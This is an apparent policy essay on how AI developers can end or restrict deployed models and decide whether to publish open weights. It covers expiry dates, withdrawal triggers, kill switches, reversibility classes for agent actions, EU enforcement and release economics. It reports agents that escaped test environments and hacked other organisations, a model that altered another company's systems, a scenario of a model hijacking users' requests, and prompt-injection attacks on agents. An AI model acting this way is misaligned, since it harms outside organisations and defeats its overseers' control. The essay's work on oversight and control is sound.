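A developer should give each deployment an end date and write down the evidence that would justify renewing it. Many European pesticides left the market when their approvals expired by default, because companies did not think them worth defending. AI deployments need much shorter periods than pesticides, perhaps three to six months. The evidence could include a record of serious incidents, new tests for faults found in other models, and an outside review. The developer should start gathering this evidence at launch, because accelerated approvals of cancer drugs ended sooner when the confirmatory trial was already running.

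Approvals for the herbicide dicamba had expiry dates, but these achieved little because the regulator wanted to keep the product. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide whether to renew an AI deployment. If the evidence for renewal is late, the deployment should shrink or end, unlike European pesticides, which stay on sale when officials miss a deadline.

The developer should also decide before launch which findings would make it restrict or stop the system. Later, people with revenue at stake can explain away a bad sign, as Merck did with the heart attacks among Vioxx users. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues about biological weapons, the trigger would be evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that took similar skill to design. The company would call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical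 customers to the previous generation of the model until it had fixed the problem.

If a trigger goes off too easily, staff learn to ignore it and customers lose service needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering the model's answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Some responses have to be automatic, because a person cannot step in before a dangerous answer reaches the user. Others need human judgement, because nobody can list every failure in advance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, adds that triggers depend on continuous logging.

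### Separate switches and a version to return to

A developer whose only control is an off switch for the whole system will hesitate to use it. California could stop Waymo's freeway driving quickly because the cars could keep working in cities. An AI provider can build separate switches for features, groups of users and places. It could then stop a model from browsing the web, cap the number of requests per hour, or end customers' ability to train the model further on their own data. In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it had no switch for nationality.

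Partial switches do not suit every fault, as the Cruise case showed. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's safety filters are failing. The company considers keeping access for trusted customers, but cuts them off too because attackers could break into their accounts.

The developer should also keep the previous version running, with enough spare computing power to handle all the traffic. OpenAI undid an update that had made its model too flattering in about a day because it had kept the old model. The spare capacity costs money, and the old version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues would also remove earlier versions when it is unclear whether they are safe. Anthropic's tests on Fable 5 support this caution, because less capable models found the same security flaws.

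### Notice, people and rehearsal

Customers need notice before a model is withdrawn and a way to take their work elsewhere. Useful export tools would cover conversations, standing instructions, test questions and any examples used for further training. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users almost no notice in 2025 and soon restored the model after protests. If a model is dangerous, however, the company should act at once and explain afterwards, because notice gives people misusing the model more time, as Facebook's notice did for developers collecting data.

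O'Brien and colleagues recommend that customers' contracts give the provider the right to restrict a model, and that any promise of uninterrupted service exclude emergencies. Otherwise a provider may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying penalties. They also want providers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Without one, a customer may face a long transition like the Pentagon's. For some uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

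One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to stop the system without asking anyone. By contrast, the FDA needed more than 60 meetings to withdraw Pepaxto. O'Brien and colleagues describe another scenario in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team on duty shuts it down under a written plan. They also describe Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop.

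Giving this power to many people would lead to some needless stops. The provider of a hosted model can reverse these quickly, but restarting should still be harder than stopping. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a restart, ideally with outsiders, and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

Finally, the developer should rehearse the withdrawal. When Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, programs that looked up settings there stopped working. The developer could move 1 percent of traffic to the fallback for an hour, record how long the switch took and what broke, and repeat the test whenever a large customer joins. This step has less evidence behind it than the others because none of the earlier cases included a documented rehearsal, but it takes little effort.

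### What a small launch saves

Suppose a fault causes 10 harmful events a day when everyone can use the system. The developer takes 14 days to detect the fault, five to decide what to do and one to remove the system. By then the fault has caused 200 events, 140 of them before detection.

A staged release that starts with 5 percent of users cuts the rate to one event every two days. If detection still took 14 days, the total would be 10 events. But developers often notice a pattern only after enough cases accumulate. If the developer still needs 140 events, detection takes 280 days. The fault then causes three more events during the six days of decision and removal, for a total of 143. Staging prevents 57 events, all of which would have occurred after detection.

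Limiting access at first doesn't reduce the total number of events if the developer expands too early. Suppose the developer sees no problem in the first 30 days and then admits everyone. By then 15 events have happened. The remaining 125 take another 12.5 days, and the last six days add 60, so the total is again 200.

Faster monitoring reduces the larger part of the harm. The table shows the effect of recognising the fault after 20 events instead of 140.

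| Launch | Events needed for detection | Days to detection | Events after detection | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 140 | 14 | 60 | 200 |
| 5% of users | 140 | 280 | 3 | 143 |
| Everyone at once | 20 | 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 5% of users | 20 | 40 | 3 | 23 |

Faster monitoring prevents 120 events in either a full or a small launch, about twice as many as staging does. It also raises the share of events that staging avoids from 29 percent to 71 percent. Deciding in one day instead of five prevents 40 events in a full launch but only two in a small one.

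A developer can detect a fault from fewer events by reviewing a sample of conversations, making it easy for the first users to report problems, and looking for the specific harms named in its withdrawal triggers. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering update measured whether users liked it, so running the test on more users would not have revealed the harm.

Small launches can also miss rare faults. A fault that would cause one event a day across all users has about an even chance of causing none in a two-week launch to 5 percent of them. A first stage without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe for everyone.

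### What AI companies have promised

AI companies' published safety policies focus on the period before launch. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promised to test for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards before deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists another common promise, which is to stop deploying models if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. This could hold back a new model, but it doesn't explain how to withdraw one that customers already use.

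Anthropic's promises have become more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", arguing that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

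Anthropic's argument also applies to some withdrawals, because customers can move to a competitor's model that is just as dangerous. The argument is weaker when only one model has the fault, as with the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, because the company can return customers to the old version the next day.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This isn't a trigger, because outsiders can't tell when the company ought to pause. Anthropic's non-binding plans from 2024 are closer to a procedure. Under these plans, if someone got round a model's safeguards, the company would respond rapidly by patching the gap, or by adjusting the model's instructions if a patch wasn't ready, and would pass difficult cases to human reviewers.

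Anthropic now also publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. These reports could serve as evidence for renewing a deployment, but publishing one is not a renewal, because the model stays available unless somebody withdraws it.

### When an AI agent's actions cannot be undone

AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks. A provider can switch an agent off, but that does not recall the emails it has sent or reverse the payments it has made. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent is working with, which its operator can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which the operator can only partly reverse. Because withdrawing an agent does not undo what it has done, somebody has to decide beforehand which actions it may take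 on its own.

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes of action, each with a default rule.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the agent | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Saving a change in a project that keeps its history | Act, then notify |
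| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it | Sending information to outsiders | Never act alone |

A change counts as R1 only if someone has recorded the previous state in full, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message sent to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it. Software that the system doesn't recognise is also R4 unless trusted information about it supports a lower class, so the default is to ask.

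Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and put 62 percent in R0 and 21 percent in R4. They then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which included attempts to trick the agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their rules would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have paused 18. The difference comes entirely from treating some web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

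The better coverage added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, but the total was already high, at 1,904. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them, the same problem O'Brien and colleagues describe with false alarms.

The classes are also uncertain. Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Half of his ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Two people using the scheme might therefore give the same tool different permissions. An action can also be reversible in one setting but not another. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

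Undoing an action can cause new harm. In the file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits whenever there were any. A safer method kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph and otherwise left the decision to a person. The software that assigns the classes does not make backups or carry out the recovery, so the reliability of an R1 label depends on the customer's own arrangements for both. A reversible action can do serious damage before anyone reverses it, so the classes also need limits on severity.

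*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for banks, has 12 classes and treats moving money as irreversible. Its highest class covers agents that create other agents or give them credentials. A group of agents may be able to do things that none could do alone, which rating single actions would miss, so its test covers the whole system. The five-class scheme is still a sensible default, mainly because it makes the operator say in advance how a mistake would be undone.

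### Legal powers over deployed models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or take measures to reduce a serious risk that the Commission's own evaluation has found. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

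This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have procedural rights (recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*), so a contested withdrawal would probably take much longer than a voluntary one.

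Separate rules will cover high-risk systems, such as AI that helps employers choose job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 20* will require a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. These duties start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities will be able to order a recall even over a formal fault, such as missing documents, if the provider does not fix it, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*.

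By early December 2026, enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

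In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during internal testing. Lawyers dispute how far the act reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may apply even to models that a company never releases. Even if it does, withdrawing a model from the market would not stop a company from testing it internally.

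The EU is also slow compared with California, which suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and nearly five months later the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Limited staffing may be part of the reason, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also depends on companies for its warnings. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's power is therefore most useful against a company that refuses to act, and a company's own triggers should work much sooner.

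The United States has taken a less formal approach. The executive order behind its voluntary framework gives officials no power to withdraw a model. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers models already in use.

When US officials wanted Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, they used export controls. This was far faster than anything the EU has done, but the US government has published no test for when it will use the power again. A company that operates in both places has to be ready for a slow, reasoned request from the EU and a sudden letter from the US government. It would lose less in either case if it could already restrict a model by country and by verified user.

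## How to decide whether to release model weights

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot return a published model to hosted-only access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. The practical question is therefore usually whether to publish now or to host the model first and decide later.

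### Option value

The theory behind this question comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses irreversible decisions such as developing a wilderness whose value nobody yet knows. People who preserve the land for now can still build on it after they learn more, whereas building removes that choice. A planner who compares the two options as if nobody would ever learn anything therefore undervalues preservation, by an amount called the option value. Option value doesn't come from a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average results should count it.

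In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with the average outcome choose the irreversible option too often.

The irreversibility effect is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices whose benefits simply add up, and less reliable when people can choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. Publishing weights resembles the all-or-nothing case, because a developer either publishes them or keeps them. Withholding them can also do lasting damage, for example if one provider gains a hold on a market that competitors can't break later.

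### A worked example

Suppose an open release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, and hosted access would bring 6 in each. With probability p, the model has a hidden danger that causes harm worth 100 in the second period if its weights are public. Hosting the model in the first period reveals the danger in time, and the developer then closes the service at a loss of 5.

If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, immediate release is worth 20 − 100p on average. Hosting first gains 6 in the first period. In the second, it gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 5 if it is not, for an average total of 16 − 15p. Hosting first is therefore better when p is above 4/85, or about 4.7 percent.

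At a risk of 10 percent, immediate release is worth 10 and hosting first is worth 14.5. Hosting for one period and then publishing without having learned anything would be worth only 6, so all of the advantage of waiting comes from what the developer learns. Immediate release has a positive average value at any risk below 20 percent. A developer who asks only whether a release would do more good than harm will therefore publish too early when the risk is between 4.7 and 20 percent, which is the mistake Henry described.

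The numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the developer knows p, that hosting is harmless and always reveals any danger, and that rivals don't affect the outcome. If hosting reveals the danger only with probability d, the developer publishes a dangerous model the rest of the time, and the threshold becomes 4.7 percent divided by d. If a rival would release an equal model anyway with probability 0.6, the harm occurs 60 percent of the time even if the developer hosts first. Hosting first is then worth 16 − 75p, and the threshold rises to 16 percent.

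| Change to the example | Hosting first is better when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Harm of 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.4% |
| Hosted access worth 9 a period instead of 6 | 1.2% |
| Hosting reveals the danger half the time | 9.4% |
| Hosting reveals the danger one time in ten | 47% |
| A rival releases an equal model with probability 0.6 | 16% |
| The same rival, and hosting reveals the danger half the time | 32% |

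The size of the worst harm has the largest effect on how likely harm must be to justify delaying release, and it is also the factor developers know least about. A risk well under 1 percent would justify waiting if a model might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, but waiting is rarely worthwhile if the model's worst fault is rudeness.

### Whether wider use reveals harm sooner

Economists disagree about how fast a technology should spread when it may do irreversible harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), concludes that society should adopt such a technology gradually at first and faster later, as people learn about the risks. Surprisingly, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

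Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the best pace of adoption depends on how people learn about harms. If they learn mainly by using a technology, slow adoption also delays the discovery of its harms. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can reverse it.

Hosting offers some of what each side wants, because many people can use a hosted model while its provider can still withdraw it. Gans's argument therefore supports a wide hosted launch better than it supports publishing weights. It also counts against a very small hosted launch, which may reveal so little that the threshold in the example rises too high for waiting to be worthwhile.

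But hosted use can't reveal everything, because people who download a model can also change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites research that removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A developer could get closer to the conditions of a release by letting vetted customers train the hosted model further. Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model this way, but the provider can notice and end the customer's access.

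A case at Meta shows how long a developer may need to host a model before releasing its weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 through its API on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that after an outside firm made a configuration mistake during security testing, the model had reached the internet and altered another company's systems. If Meta had published the weights at launch, people could have downloaded them for nearly four weeks before learning of the incident. When the article was written, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

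### If a rival would release an equal model anyway

The 16 percent threshold counts the harm from the rival's release but none of the benefit. If the rival publishes at the start, the public gets most of the benefits of an open model from the rival and loses very little when the developer delays. Counting both harm and benefit lowers the threshold to about 5.2 percent, close to where it began. The higher figure applies to a developer that wants the benefits for itself, such as customers and reputation. If the goal is to benefit the public, a rival's likely release is a much weaker reason to hurry.

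The probability of 0.6 can also mislead. If five rivals each have a 17 percent chance of releasing an equal model, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one will. Every developer can then truthfully say that someone else would probably release one, although each developer individually would probably have held back. This is a reason for common rules, which can change what all of them do at once.

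Withholding the weights of a dangerous frontier model probably delays an open equivalent by months, not years, judging by how far open models trail closed ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes an estimate of this gap from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On tests of hacking skill, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. It is somewhat longer on extended tasks, which more closely resemble real attacks.

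Whether those months help depends on who lacks the model during them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares well-resourced attackers, casual attackers and defenders. When weights are withheld, each group looks for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign model, and finds one at a random time with a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also how much a release would raise its chance of having access at that point.

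After one year at these rates, strong attackers have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, and defenders have a 50 percent chance. An open release would have raised the chance of access by 39 percentage points for strong attackers and 50 for defenders. Casual attackers have hardly any other route, so they would gain almost the full 100 points. A release narrows the gap between defenders and strong attackers, but it also gives the model to many weak attackers.

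Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not measure them. The model compares four policies: permanent hosting, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best for some values of the 13 inputs, so the model doesn't settle whether to release. It is mainly useful for showing what a developer would have to measure, above all how quickly each group could get an equivalent elsewhere. The modeled losses from withholding can include one-time events, such as a breach at the provider or political capture of it.

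### Safeguards a developer can add before release

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the methods available to developers. The two highest rated are filtering the training data to make a model less dangerous and full-access audits to measure the danger that remains. The ratings are the researchers' best guesses.

Filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns it. In an experiment by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting attempts to teach the model the dangerous material. It did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. People can undo current defences added after training in minutes, using a few dozen training examples.

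The evidence on filtering training data is still mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but threw out many harmless documents. Another team found that its filter did not work when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole field of knowledge and poorly for habits such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer also has to choose the filter before an expensive training run, and may learn only at the end that it failed.

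In a full-access audit, the auditors get the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as they can, including by training it on harmful material. This is the relevant test for an open release because users will be able to do the same. A clean audit still leaves a good deal of risk. Suppose 10 percent of models like this one are dangerous and the audit catches half of them. A clean result then lowers the risk only to 5.3 percent, still above the threshold in the example. An audit that caught 80 percent would lower it to 2.2 percent. Auditors also can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet.

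Gated access gives the weights only to approved people, but it is fragile. Meta released LLaMA this way, and the weights leaked within a week. Staged access through a hosted service is safer because users never get a copy of the weights. AISI's researchers suggest monitoring use at each stage and collecting information about customers so that the developer can choose whom to admit.

Early access for defenders gives selected organisations the model before everyone else to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, though it kept the model hosted. The head start helps only if defenders finish repairs before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need six months on average and get a six-month window, the chance that a defender finishes in time is about 52 percent, using Commey's baseline rate for strong attackers. Doubling the window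 raises it to 64 percent, while halving the average repair time raises it to 74 percent. Paying for repairs to be installed may therefore help more than a longer delay. The developer also has to choose whom to include, and can easily leave out small organisations and volunteer software maintainers.

Developers can also ship filters alongside the weights. Anyone can switch these off, so they won't stop a determined attacker, but they may still prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse. In Commey's model, casual attackers gain the most from an open release, so discouraging them has some value.

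### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights and reduced the dangerous data used to train it. The company launched the model in its apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company published them.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth.

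The comparison with other open models is more favourable. Moonshot said it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. It reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The uncut version would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. On this one measure, Moonshot's release gave attackers little they could not already download.

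The cuts are probably shallow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts cannot have removed anything that K3 had already learned. In the experiment by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford, by contrast, the data was filtered from the start. Others might recover the missing 9.5 points by training the model on hacking examples, and there seems to be no public test of how much effort that would take.

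Kimi K3's size gives some protection. It has nearly 3 trillion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest WizardLM-2, so most people will have to use it through companies that rent out computing power. Well-resourced attackers could still run their own copies.

The hosted period lasted only 12 days, and it is unclear what Moonshot learned from it. Moonshot had also announced the deadline for publishing the weights on the first day, so it had little room to change its mind. The release was staged, but it lacked the decision between stages about whether to proceed, which is what makes waiting useful.

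An outside test of K3.1 Pro would make the safety case much stronger. NIST, the American standards agency, has published a joint British and American evaluation of the earlier Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking by Moonshot's measure, so K3's results can't replace a test of the newer model.

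### The case for openness

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, companies responded with Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations have signed it, according to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal software project. The signatories include Microsoft and Meta, which have both failed to recall models, as well as Google, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

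The signatories argue that open weights let outsiders examine a model and find its weaknesses. This is probably the best-established benefit. Some research on how models work needs direct access to the weights, which a hosted service doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

The letter also argues that open models help competition, since a small company can build on one without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2 percent to national incomes, and acknowledge that few studies have looked at open-weight models themselves.

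The signatories say that people who protect computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models. Commey's model supports this claim when defenders are slower than attackers to find substitutes. It doesn't support the letter's broader suggestion that openness may be among the most important routes to safety, because openness also helps casual attackers.

The events of June strengthened the argument about independence. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, customers could do nothing about it, but a company with a downloaded model could have kept working. However, a year-old open model is enough to protect an organisation against a sudden shutdown, so this benefit is a good reason to have open models and a weaker reason to publish the weights of every new frontier model.

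Many of the signatories would also profit from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run the models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

### Tiers, limits and who decides

Few people in the dispute want a general ban on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that the company supported one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous a model must be before anyone may hold back its weights, and who must prove the danger.

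The founder of Drupal would let a government block a release only if clear evidence showed that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He wrote that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed this line, though he expected one to.

His second condition is sensible because it depends on whether a rival would release an equal model anyway. The demand for clear evidence is harder to defend, because clear evidence of harm from a published model tends to arrive after people have copied it, and in the worked example waiting is the better choice at a risk of only 5 percent. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. A high standard of proof makes sense for a permanent ban, because a government could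 abuse that power or use it to protect large companies from competition. A temporary hold has much smaller downsides, so it needs less proof.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to review open models before release. The administration's voluntary framework apparently excludes them. He thinks the government could enforce a ban on models that fail by acting against large cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face, and by cooperating with China. Enforcement would work better for a model of 3 trillion weights than for one that fits on a laptop, and a ban after release would still leave copies in circulation. His proposal for reviews before release is the stronger half of his argument because it doesn't depend on such enforcement.

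Other proposals sort models into tiers. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only after credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They recommend open weights for the lowest tier, allow gated or open weights in the middle and rule out public weights at the top. A model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record each indicate a tier, and the highest one applies, so a developer can't get a powerful system into the learning tier by calling it educational.

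Any tier that covers models near the frontier has a weakness, because the frontier moves. A model that belongs in the top tier today may look ordinary in a year, but it will be no less able to help an attacker. Limits based on specific dangerous abilities avoid this problem. Tse and colleagues take roughly that approach and set stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models, because a hosted model's other safeguards can reduce some of the risk. A company with open models of its own helped write those limits. The limits cover both misuse and loss of control over AI systems. But the framework's list of risks that open release makes worse leaves out loss of control, because the team found no substantial evidence that publishing weights adds to it.

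### Setting the terms of a hosted period

Whatever the law requires, a developer can use its own hosted period to decide whether to release the weights. It can apply the same written triggers and outside approval to the release as to a hosted deployment, and set no publication date until it has the answers it needs. This works like a default expiry in reverse, because the weights stay unreleased unless the developer meets those conditions.

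The hosted period should last long enough for problems to appear. At Meta, that took nearly four weeks. During the hosted period, auditors can try to retrain the model for harmful purposes, and selected defenders can use it to make repairs. A delay of a few months is a smaller loss than it seems if the model's main advantage over its rivals would last about that long.

The developer should compare its model with the best open one at the end of the period as well as the beginning, because a rival may have published something better in the meantime. If its model adds no dangerous ability to what anyone can already download, the developer has little reason to wait longer.
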